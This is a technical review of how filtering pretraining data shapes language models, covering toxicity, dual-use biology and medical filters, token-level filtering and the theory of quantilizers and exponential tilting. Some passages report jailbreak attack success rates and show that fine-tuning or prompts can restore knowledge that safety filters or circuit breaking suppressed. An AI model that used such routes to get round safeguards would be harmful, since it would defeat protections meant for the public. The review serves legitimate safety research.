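Filtering can increase any kind of document's share of the corpus by a factor of at most 1/Z, which also limits the harm a faulty score can do. In the table's example, mis-scored documents grew from 0.5% of the corpus to 50% of the top 1%, a factor of 100, which is the most the bound allows. Gao's random cut obeys the same bound because no document can pass with a probability above 1. At his strictest setting, the factor is about 14.6.

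Taylor's quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted set of actions, turns the bound into a guarantee. As Carey states the theorem, suppose the true value of an action is the objective's value minus a hidden cost that is never negative and averages k over the trusted set. Choosing from the top fraction q can then raise the average hidden cost to at most k/q. Translated to a corpus with pass rate Z, this gives

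mean true value of kept documents ≥ mean score − k / Z

With normally distributed scores and an average hidden cost of k = 0.02 standard deviations, the guarantee at different pass rates is as follows.

| Share kept | Mean score | Largest hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.20 | 1.55 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 0.40 | 1.66 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
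| 0.1% | 3.37 | 20.00 | −16.63 |

Halving the pass rate doubles the worst-case hidden harm but raises the mean score by less each time. The guarantee is therefore best at a moderate pass rate, here around 5%. A developer who expects less hidden harm could filter more strictly. The worst case occurs only if documents with hidden harm pass as often as the bound permits, so a strict filter may do much better in practice.

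Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a robot hop and playing pinball. He gave each program a flawed objective, such as leaning forward instead of hopping. Programs that maximized the objective scored well on it but badly on the real task, where quantilizers did better. However, only the strictest quantilizer in the hopping task clearly beat imitating the human demonstrations with no selection at all. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

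The guarantee fails if hidden value has no upper limit. Gao's filter went wrong in that direction, removing books and medical text whose value the score did not reflect. Carey also considers the case where hidden value can be arbitrarily large but hidden harm is limited. The best guarantee then comes from either copying the trusted distribution or choosing the single highest-scoring action, not from a quantilizer in between. A corpus can't consist of one document, so leaving the corpus unfiltered is the safest option for a developer whose main fear is losing valuable text.

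## Can a model trained without toxic text still recognise it?

A toxicity score doesn't measure what a model can learn about toxicity from a toxic document. Training on a page of insults makes a model more likely to write insults, but it may also help the model recognise them. Producing abuse and recognising it are separate abilities. A company that moderates a forum with a language model mainly needs recognition. A public chatbot should produce no abuse, but it also has to recognise abusive messages to respond sensibly.

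### Why a filter should weaken both abilities

Filtering directly reduces how often a model produces toxic text, because words that lead towards rejected documents become rarer in the training data. It affects recognition less directly, because pretraining trains the model only to predict the next word. The model learns to tell abuse from other writing only where that helps its predictions.

Suppose some pages open with "You know what those families are like." Hateful pages continue with an accusation, and harmless ones with a joke about noisy dinners. A model that can tell from small cues which kind of page it is reading will predict the rest better. If a share q of these pages is hateful, knowing the kind of page can lower the loss by at most

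−q · ln q − (1 − q) · ln(1 − q) nats per page

Learning the cues that mark a page as hateful can lower the model's loss by up to 0.69 nats if half the pages are hateful, 0.50 if a fifth are, and 0.06 if one in a hundred is. If the filter removes every hateful page, learning the cues doesn't lower the loss at all.

The model would still learn something about abuse, because news reports, court records and dictionaries describe it. A developer can also train the model on labelled examples of abuse after pretraining, but how well that works may depend on the distinctions the model has already learned.

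### Toxicity filters in 2023

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, one of the largest early experiments on both abilities, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of C4 and the Pile. For the toxicity tests, they removed documents whose Perspective score exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0.95 down to 0.3. Their version of C4 still contained the pages that its usual word list removes, so they also tested that list as a separate filter.

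To test recognition, the researchers fine-tuned each model (continued its training) on a small set of labelled examples, then tested it on new ones. The examples came from Social Bias Frames, which covers offensive stereotypes; DynaHate, which contains hate speech written to fool classifiers; and ToxiGen, which contains subtle machine-written statements about minorities. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random toxic example as more toxic than a random harmless one.

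The researchers tested how often the models produced toxic text without fine-tuning. Each model continued a set of prompts many times, and the researchers counted how often Perspective gave a continuation a toxicity value of at least 0.5. The table shows the average percentage change from a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

| Toxicity limit | C4 kept | Recognition | Production | Pile kept | Recognition | Production |
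|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7 | 0.0 | 99.1% | −0.5 | −1.9 |
| 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9 | −9.0 | 97.4% | −0.9 | −9.2 |
| 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6 | −23.8 | 90.8% | −1.0 | −18.1 |
| 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8 | −35.0 | 80.7% | −1.6 | −26.7 |
| 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2 | −52.1 | 60.1% | −2.7 | −31.1 |
| word list | 78.6% | −1.8 | −25.6 | 70.7% | −1.6 | −28.0 |

As the filter became stricter, models became worse at both recognising and producing toxic text, but their ability to produce it fell much further. The same classifier, Perspective, filtered the training text and graded the output, so part of that fall may reflect its biases. The recognition tests used labels from other sources.

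Most of the losses in recognition are small compared with the noise. Longpre and colleagues reported two scores for unfiltered C4 on Social Bias Frames, 91.2 and 93.1. Still, recognition fell at every stricter limit in both corpora, which chance alone would rarely produce. The largest drop, on C4 at a limit of 0.3, remained after fine-tuning on thousands of labelled examples. It came mostly from DynaHate, where scores on two sets of examples fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. Scores on the other two collections fell by less than 2 points.

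The researchers also tried an inverse filter that removed the 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores. Recognition rose by 1.4% and production by 15.6%. The gain on Social Bias Frames was 2.0 points, about the same as the gap between the two unfiltered results, so it is weak evidence that extra toxic text helps. Accuracy on question-answering tasks unrelated to toxicity rose by 1.7% with the inverse filter and fell by 2.7% at the strictest limit, though the researchers note that training on less text could explain the fall.

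Longpre and colleagues advised developers to prioritise a model's ability to recognise toxic text during pretraining, since later methods could reduce how much of it the model produces. Welbl and colleagues had already found in 2021 that one such method, screening a model's output as it generates text, sharply lowered toxicity scores. Combining the screen with a filtered training corpus lowered them further.

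### Why quality filters made models more toxic

Longpre and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a quality classifier that Google had used for its PaLM and GLaM models. The classifier scores text 0 if it resembles Wikipedia and books and 1 if it doesn't. The researchers removed documents that scored above a threshold and measured the same changes.

| Limit on the quality classifier | C4 kept | Recognition | Production |
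|---|---|---|---|
| 0.975 | 90.6% | −0.1 | +7.3 |
| 0.95 | 83.9% | +1.1 | +10.4 |
| 0.9 | 73.3% | +1.2 | +11.1 |
| 0.7 | 45.6% | +1.8 | +9.6 |

Quality filtering slightly improved recognition at every limit except the mildest, and it increased toxic output at every limit. According to one caption in the paper, recognition fell, but the figures under it and the main text show a rise. The gains in recognition are again no larger than the difference between the two unfiltered results.

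The paper partly explains the toxic output by the finding that, in both corpora, documents with high toxicity scores also scored higher for quality than documents with low toxicity scores. Books contained more profanity and sexual content than most other sources, yet the classifier ranked them among the best text. A filter that favours book-like writing therefore keeps a lot of strong language.

This can't be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-quality documents also raised production, by 9.7%. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single quality score is not enough to explain the behaviour. Their experiments on the Pile fit the idea that some sources help a model both recognise and produce toxic text. Leaving out all books lowered recognition by 1.3% and production by 6.2%, and leaving out Common Crawl lowered them by 1.9% and 2.1%.

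### Adding text from 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the opposite of filtering by adding toxic text to a fairly clean corpus. They suspected that a model which rarely sees toxicity represents it poorly. A neural network often has to represent more features than its internal state has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap, and pushing the model away from one feature disturbs the others.

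The researchers first tested this in a tiny network with four internal dimensions, trained on sequences made from 12 patterns. For each pattern, they measured the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other pattern's, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for directions along the same line. With 12 directions in four dimensions, at least one pair must have a similarity of about 0.43 or more. Patterns that were rare in training overlapped more than common ones, and the extra overlap shrank as they were made more frequent.

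They then trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its unrestricted discussions. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the text, in steps of five percentage points. Without fine-tuning, the models saw four worked examples and then answered "yes" or "no". Their recognition of ToxiGen's toxic statements improved steadily as the 4chan share rose.

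General ability hardly changed with the share of 4chan text in the training data. With total tokens held equal, MMLU accuracy was 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. The researchers call this effect minimal. Random guessing among the four options gives 25%. The average over eight other benchmarks stayed between 51% and 52%.

The researchers trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head, one of the components that carry information between positions in a text. Probes on the model trained with 25% 4chan text were more accurate on average, by between 0.67 and 1.18 percentage points, than probes on the model trained without it. The difference was clearest among the heads with the most accurate probes, which matter most for steering. Of the 50 vocabulary entries closest to each model's toxicity direction,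 about 11 were toxic for the model that had seen 4chan and about six for the one that had not.

A model that represents toxicity more distinctly should be easier to detoxify. The researchers tried an instruction in the prompt and activation steering, which shifts the activity of 30 heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one people preferred. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for text generated from two sets of prompts, and the model's loss on ordinary web text.

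| Method | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
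| strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Before any treatment, the model trained with 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the cleaner model. After every treatment, it was less toxic than the cleaner model given the same treatment. For steering, the benefit peaked when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data, and toxicity rose again at higher shares.

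Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the cleaner one, so the comparison is less one-sided when loss is taken into account. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the cleaner model gave similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO result does not have this problem because the losses were nearly equal.

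Li, Chen and colleagues also ran an automated attack that searches for prompts that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, it succeeded on 80% of 200 requests against the cleaner model and 82% against the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%, a gap of 15 requests that could easily be due to chance.

### How far the 4chan result reaches

The paper claims to answer definitively whether to filter toxic text, but its experiments can't support so strong a claim. The models were small, and increasing their size could have an effect in either direction. Larger models have more internal dimensions, which should leave more room for a rare feature, but they also learn more features.

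All the toxic text came from one forum with its own slang and targets. ToxiGen's statements about minorities probably resemble that forum's posts more than they resemble threats between former partners. The researchers also didn't train a comparison model with an equal amount of harmless forum text added to its data, so some of the benefit may have come from informal conversation rather than toxicity.

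The starting corpus, C4, also contained some toxic text. By Welbl and colleagues' count, 0.6% of its documents had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. The smallest addition of 4chan text was 5%, several times that share. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when a threshold reduces toxic text from 0.6% of a corpus to 0.1%, which is closer to the choice most developers face.

### Unfamiliar text and abusive text

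In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed medical text from a corpus and trained probes to tell medical tokens from others. Probes on models trained on the filtered corpus did almost as well as probes on a model trained on the full corpus, and the gap closed as the models grew. This seems at first to contradict the idea that models can't recognise what a filter removed.

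The filtered models were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models had learned to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. That works for recognising medical text, because filtering it out removes most of its vocabulary from the training data, but it works badly for abuse. A model trained on clean text has still seen nearly every word in a typical insult, only in other contexts.

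They also trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. A model trained on text with the medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. A model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions nearly as often as health questions. A developer who filters by document could therefore find it harder to teach a model which questions to refuse, at least for a subject like medicine.

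### Training only on the safest text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) graded web text for harm from 0 to 5 and trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters only on text graded 0, a very strict threshold. They then gave the model safety training, followed by training on school mathematics, which often weakens the effects of safety training. The model complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on unfiltered text.

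Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. They rewrote harmful text instead of restoring it. For example, they turned a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. Adding rewritten versions of text graded 1 to 3 lowered compliance to 33.6%. Dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request lowered it to 25.1%, and essays on why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0%.

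A model can recognise a harmful request and still comply, so compliance doesn't directly measure recognition. The strict filter also removed a lot of ordinary text, which may have contributed to the higher compliance rate. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that variants of one of these filtered models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models, although filtering out text related to biological threats did make models resistant.

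Whether later training can restore recognition remains uncertain. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a three-billion-parameter Llama model to write less toxic text also made it better at classifying tweets that express hate indirectly. However, the experiment didn't include a model trained on toxicity-filtered text for comparison. In the 2023 experiments, fine-tuning left a small deficit in recognition after mild filtering and a larger one after strict filtering.

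### Keeping some toxic text or removing it

The main argument for removing toxic text from training data is that the model then produces less of it. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested this on a very small corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting them reduced the model's social bias significantly and its general performance slightly. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance as much but reduced bias less, so the performance loss came from having less text and the drop in bias from having less toxicity. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a related method that identifies individual harmful tokens and suppresses their effect during training. The method cut toxicity by up to ten times compared with an untreated model and up to three times compared with methods such as DPO.

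Removing toxic text matters most if other people will control the model after its release. Anyone who downloads the parameters can skip the steering or undo the safety training, leaving a model closer to the pretrained model, which was clearly more toxic after training on 4chan text. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep both in place, so it benefits more from the stronger response to DPO. It can also train a separate classifier to recognise abuse, although its chatbot would still have to understand abusive messages to answer them well.

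Many developers combine filtering with later training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual and other unsuitable material before pretraining, then training a second copy of the model for safety and merging its behaviour into the final one. This approach relies on later training to teach the model whatever filtering kept it from learning.

On the 2023 figures, a moderate threshold looks better than a very strict one. On C4, lowering the toxicity limit from 0.9 to 0.5 cut the production of toxic text by another 26 percentage points and its recognition by 0.9 points. Lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.3 cut production by 17 more points but recognition by 3.4, and discarded another 15% of the corpus. A developer who needs a moderation tool would therefore choose a higher limit than one who needs a polite writing assistant.

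Corpus size may matter as much as the threshold. The 10% share of 4chan text amounted to only about 2 billion tokens. If a filter left 0.4% of unacceptable text in a corpus as large as DCLM-Baseline, as the strict threshold did in the earlier invented example, the model would still train on about 15 billion tokens of unacceptable text. In the main 4chan experiments, the amount of toxic text and its share of the corpus rose together, so the results can't show which of the two improves recognition. Large filtered corpora may already contain enough abuse for a model to learn from if the amount matters, but they probably don't if the share matters.

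## How lasting is the loss of knowledge that filtering causes?

A model can learn to write sneering remarks from very little text, because ordinary writing already contains the words and a few examples in a prompt can show the model how to combine them.

Filtering can permanently remove a fact. Suppose one web page gives the year in which a village built its bridge, and nothing else in the corpus implies that year. If a filter removes the page, the remaining text is the same whatever the true year was, so no training procedure can recover the year from it. If a hundred years are equally plausible, a model of any size has an average loss of at least ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, on the answer.

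Conditioning a corpus should therefore remove an ability only if the ability depends on facts that the kept text neither states nor implies. Otherwise it makes the ability rarer or weaker. Facts stated on many pages are hard to remove completely. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the pages that state a fact, and its misses are independent. It has a 95% chance of removing every copy of a fact stated on one page, a 60% chance if the fact is on ten pages, and a 0.6% chance if it is on a hundred.

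Facts can also survive filtering as fragments of documents on other subjects. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but the model picked up basic French because some of them quoted a little French, as Rathi and Radford recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

### A filter for dual-use biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep models from learning dual-use biology, which people can apply to both good and harmful ends. They measured the result with a public multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless in themselves but stand in for more dangerous knowledge.

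Their filter had two stages. The first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 specialist terms, which a language model had extracted from scientific papers on the unwanted subjects. The second ran the flagged documents through a classifier trained on about 198,000 documents and kept those it labeled harmless in the training data. The most compute-intensive version of this process used less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

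The word list caught 98% of the dual-use documents in a test set, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The test set contained many difficult cases, such as general biology papers. Used alone on the real corpus, the list removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage, which had a higher share of scientific text. Adding the classifier, set to discard documents with a dual-use probability above about 1%, reduced the share removed from the final stage to 4.96%. Raising the threshold to 50% reduced the share removed to 0.94% in the main stage and 2.02% in the final one. If the classifier was right at that setting, about nine in ten of the documents that the word list removed from the main stage were harmless.

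The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, repeating a little of the remaining text to replace what they had removed. In one test of dual-use knowledge, the model saw four possible answers and chose one. In the other, it rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. The last column of the table averages four tests of general ability.

| Main-stage filter | Final-stage filter | Dual-use, multiple choice | Dual-use, answers rated separately | General ability |
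|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| word list | word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| word list | word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| word list and classifier | word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Random guessing scores 25% on both dual-use tests. The filtered models scored about that when they rated each answer separately, but about 10 points higher on the multiple-choice version, perhaps because a model can often guess from the form of the answers. On the original test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers had already dropped the 405 questions that three other models answered correctly from the answer choices alone, but weaker clues may remain. They also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were unused to multiple-choice questions. Practice on other subjects raised the dual-use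 scores of both filtered and unfiltered models by about 2 points, so the gap between them remained.

Filtering hardly reduced general ability. The higher averages in the last two rows come mostly from LAMBADA and may be due more to chance than to the filter. The four tests could also miss a loss in some narrow subject, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing this much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't measure.

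The researchers also mixed documents with deliberately wrong biology into the final stage. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the dual-use tests. The researchers suspect that the documents familiarised the models with the vocabulary of biology, which helped them guess.

### Further training

Developers can also suppress knowledge after pretraining. Circuit breaking, for example, trains a finished model so that its internal activity becomes scrambled whenever an unwanted subject comes up. At first, it worked about as well as filtering. O'Brien and colleagues then continued training the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking even though it contained nothing about the suppressed subject. The same text left the filtered models' dual-use scores unchanged. Circuit breaking had apparently hidden knowledge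 that was still in the model, whereas the filtered models had never acquired it.

The researchers then trained the models on text about the removed subject itself. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected only after pretraining. That is less than 0.1% of the text in the original training run. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not a large amount in absolute terms, and that anyone able to do this much training could probably do more. They therefore present filtering as one of several layers of protection, and expect that good text on the subject would be harder to obtain than the computing power.

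### Knowledge in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. Researchers tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers, asking each question with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models answered well when they had the summary. Finding an answer in a passage is a general skill, which a model can learn as well from the kept text as from the removed text.

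Circuit breaking made models worse at using the summaries, so it complements filtering. No combination of the two worked when the researchers both trained a model further on the subject and gave it the summary.

This weakness matters most for a model that can search the web, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find a document through a search tool could also read it themselves, so the model may add little. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could even make use of the weakness by training the model without dual-use knowledge and connecting it to a specialist database only for users it trusts.

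### Why filtering works less well on manner

The experiments with 4chan text and with very strict safety filters suggested that filtering for toxicity sometimes makes models harder to control. O'Brien and colleagues explain the contrast by distinguishing knowledge from propensities, which are tendencies to respond in certain ways, such as abusively or by trying to comply with a harmful request. Precise knowledge comes from a small part of the corpus, so a filter can remove its source, but a model doesn't need such knowledge to adopt a tone or agree to a request.

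To test the idea, they compared two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on unfiltered text and one on text filtered for harm. After a prompt full of examples of compliance, the filtered model was much more likely than the unfiltered one to comply with a harmful request. This fits the distinction, since examples in a prompt can demonstrate a manner of responding. The evidence is limited because the models were small and the two filters differed in more than subject matter.

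### A smaller effect at Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers scored every document for harmfulness and removed those that scored above a threshold. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool, so the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of documents.

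At the chosen threshold, accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. Scores on prose, code, mathematics and general knowledge did not drop significantly, although the mathematics results were noisy. Filtering too aggressively reduced ability in ordinary chemistry and biology more than any other harmless ability.

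The classifier that scored best in Chen and colleagues' preliminary tests did not make the best filter. It was a large language model that followed written instructions about what to flag, and it scored 0.96 on a measure that combines precision and catch rate, against 0.94 for a small fine-tuned classifier. The large model needed too much compute to read the whole corpus, so the researchers had it check only the documents that the small classifier flagged. Models trained on the filtered text knew slightly more about the hazardous subjects than models trained on unfiltered text. A language model had generated the test documents, and the researchers suspect that these differ too much from real web pages for the scores to predict how well a filter works.

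Chen and colleagues found a partial loss of knowledge, but they left to future work how much of it further training or a prompt would restore. Their result therefore doesn't show how long the loss lasts. The unfiltered model also knew little, scoring 8.7 points above guessing, which left less room for a filter to have an effect.

### Removing documents or tokens

Documents rarely stay on one subject. A thousand-token article about greenhouse farming might include 40 tokens on food poisoning. A document filter for medical text has to either keep those 40 tokens or discard the 960 harmless ones with them, while a token filter can remove only the 40.

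Rathi and Radford measured how often this problem arises, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trying to preserve biology, the field closest to it. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. If the flagged documents were of average length, the filter removed 9% of the corpus in medical text and another 9% in harmless text. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token, so at least 59% of all documents passed the filter with some medical text still in them.

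Rathi and Radford compared the two methods by varying the thresholds so that each removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then training models with 521 million parameters on the remaining text. At the same loss on medical text, models trained with token filtering consistently had a lower loss on biology. Token filtering therefore removed as much medical ability with less damage to harmless ability.

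Token filters make mistakes too. The best classifier had an error rate of 11%, measured against the researchers' own labels, and deliberately increasing the errors even slightly made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold could partly make up for a poor classifier. It removed nearly all the medical text and much of the other text, and larger models could still learn most other subjects from what remained, though performance on everything else fell somewhat.

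A token can be filtered by masking or removal. Masking leaves the token in the text but omits it from the loss, so the model still receives it as input but isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, which keeps it out of the input but breaks up the sentence. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, removal raised the loss on medical text to the level an unfiltered model would reach with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The seven-thousandth figure is approximate because the unfiltered models spanned less than a thousandfold range of compute, so the estimate extrapolates from their trend.

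On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance, while their scores on subjects far from medicine were unaffected. The filtered models could still write in the style of health advice, but the content could be wrong. When asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, one model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

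### How long the loss lasts in larger models

When Rathi and Radford continued training their filtered models on medical text, the loss of knowledge lasted longest after token removal. They compared filtering with an unlearning method, which tries to erase a subject from a finished model. At 1.8 billion parameters, regaining the unfiltered model's performance took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning, 3 times as many after masking and 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

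That last figure is far below the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering. Their word list was broad enough to catch almost every relevant document, whereas Rathi and Radford's document classifier missed much medical text. The studies also used different suppression methods and recovery measures, so the two ratios aren't directly comparable.

The gap in medical ability between filtered and unfiltered models widened as models grew, but larger models also needed less further training to close it, relative to the compute spent on pretraining. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering may become less effective in sufficiently capable models, which could learn from the few passages that a filter misses or from a handful of examples in a prompt. Such models might also work out a removed fact from others that remain. O'Brien has since written on LessWrong, an online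 forum, that aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't hold up as models improve. He worries that companies treat it as a robust solution for models whose parameters anyone can download.

Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective than filtering from the beginning. For models that stay on a company's servers, Rathi and Radford suggest the developer could filter throughout pretraining, offer that version to the public, and then teach the removed material to a second copy for vetted users without training it from scratch.

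Developers' own documents contain little about how well filters for hazardous knowledge work in their largest models. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes scrubbing personal data from the pretraining corpus but leaves filters for specific harms to future models. Anthropic has proposed GRAM, an alternative to filtering meant to control access to dual-use abilities, but has not tested it at the scale of its leading models. The company also warns that some of these abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either GRAM or filtering to separate cleanly.

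## How does soft weighting differ from a threshold in theory?

Soft weighting gives each document a weight that rises gradually with its score, so poor documents still have some influence on training. This is enough for a developer who only wants better text on average, but keeping a particular fact out of a model takes a threshold, because the developer has to remove nearly every page that states it. The form of soft weighting with the clearest theory is the exponential tilt, which here uses the score as the reward.

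### The nearest corpus under two requirements

If a developer wants to meet one requirement while staying as close as possible to the original distribution p, measured by KL divergence, that requirement determines the method.

| Requirement | Nearest distribution | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| every document scores at least t | p(x) · 1[s(x) ≥ t] / Z | −ln Z |
| the mean score is m | p(x) · exp(s(x) / β) / Z_β | m / β − ln Z_β |

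In the second row, β is the value that makes the mean score equal m. *disco* (2023) presents a toolkit for controlling generative models and gives both formulas in a form that allows several requirements at once.

The result for thresholds was proved earlier, and the proof for the tilt is similar. Let q be any distribution whose mean score is m. The definition of the tilt p_β implies that ln(p_β(x) / p(x)) = s(x) / β − ln Z_β. Therefore

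KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p_β) + Σ q(x) · ln(p_β(x) / p(x)) = KL(q ‖ p_β) + m / β − ln Z_β

The last two terms are the same for every q with mean score m. Only KL(q ‖ p_β) varies, and it is zero if q equals p_β and positive otherwise, so the tilt is the unique nearest distribution with that mean score. The proof works because the logarithm of the weight is linear in the score, so its average depends only on the mean score.

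As 1/β grows from zero, the mean score rises steadily from the corpus average towards the highest score, so a suitable β exists for any mean in between. The procedure in *disco* starts from a random value of 1/β and repeatedly adjusts it according to the gap between the current mean and the required one. At the final value, raising the required mean by another 0.01 adds about 0.01 / β nats to the distance. Because 1/β grows with the required mean, each increase of this size adds more than the last.

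### The example corpus at a mean score of 0.70

In the five-kind example corpus, a threshold of 0.5 raises the mean score from 0.58 to 0.70. A tilt with β of about 0.33 reaches the same mean.

| Kind of text | Score | Original | Threshold | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference articles | 0.9 | 10% | 14.3% | 21.6% |
| News | 0.8 | 20% | 28.6% | 32.0% |
| Forum talk | 0.6 | 40% | 57.1% | 34.9% |
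| War memoirs | 0.4 | 20% | 0% | 9.6% |
| Abuse | 0.1 | 10% | 0% | 1.9% |
| KL divergence from the original, in nats | | 0 | 0.357 | 0.167 |
| Effective sample size | | 100% | 70% | 75% |

The tilt moves less than half as far from the original corpus as the threshold, and it keeps some of the memoirs and some abuse. To offset the low scores of these documents, it has to favour the best documents more strongly than the threshold does. Reference articles become 2.16 times as common, compared with 1.43 times under the threshold, and forum talk becomes less common even though it passes the threshold.

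A threshold reaches a given mean score with the smallest possible increase in any one document's probability. This matters if the highest scores are the least trustworthy, as Goodhart's law suggests they may be. If some reference articles are spam that the classifier scored too high, the tilt multiplies their probability by 2.16.

A developer can also combine the two methods. The theorem that Khalifa and colleagues use covers mixed requirements, such as a minimum score of 0.3 for every document and a mean score of 0.70. The distribution nearest the original that meets both requirements comes from deleting the abuse and tilting what remains. In the example, this takes a β of about 0.39, leaves memoirs at 11.3% and gives a distribution 0.189 nats from the original. That is only 0.022 nats farther than tilting alone.

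### How much text the weights leave

Unequal weights make a corpus less informative than its size suggests, because a few heavily weighted documents can dominate the average. Suppose each document's loss varies independently with the same variance σ². The variance of the weighted average loss is then

σ² · Σ w² / (Σ w)²

where w is a document's weight and the sums run over the corpus. An average over n equally weighted documents has variance σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

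n = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) notes that this number always lies between 1 and the number of documents N, and that a small value is a sign of unreliable estimates. For a thousand documents in the example corpus, the tilt's weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 1,332, so n is about 750. After the threshold, 700 documents remain with equal weight, so n is 700.

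The tilt does not always have this small advantage. If the scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the corpus, a tilt shifts the distribution up by 1/β without changing its width, which makes the comparison with a threshold simple to solve.

| Share the threshold keeps | Mean score of both methods | KL, threshold | KL, tilt | Effective size, threshold | Effective size, tilt |
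|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 70% | 78% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 50% | 53% |
| 10% | 1.75 | 2.30 | 1.54 | 10% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 2.67 | 4.61 | 3.55 | 1% | 0.08% |

The tilt always has a smaller KL divergence than the threshold, as the proof shows, but under strict selection it also has a much smaller effective sample size. In the last row, the tilt puts half of the weight on the top 0.4% of documents. A developer who wants the mean score of a top-10% cut would do better with the threshold if noise is the main concern.

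The answer also depends on how one measures effective size. *Importance Sampling* (2015) shows that, for a large corpus, the standard measure is at most about N · exp(−KL), where KL is the divergence of the weighted distribution from the original. A threshold reaches this limit exactly, because its exp(−KL) equals its pass rate. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes using the limit itself as the measure. By that measure, the tilt in the 10% row has an effective size of 21%, about twice the threshold's.

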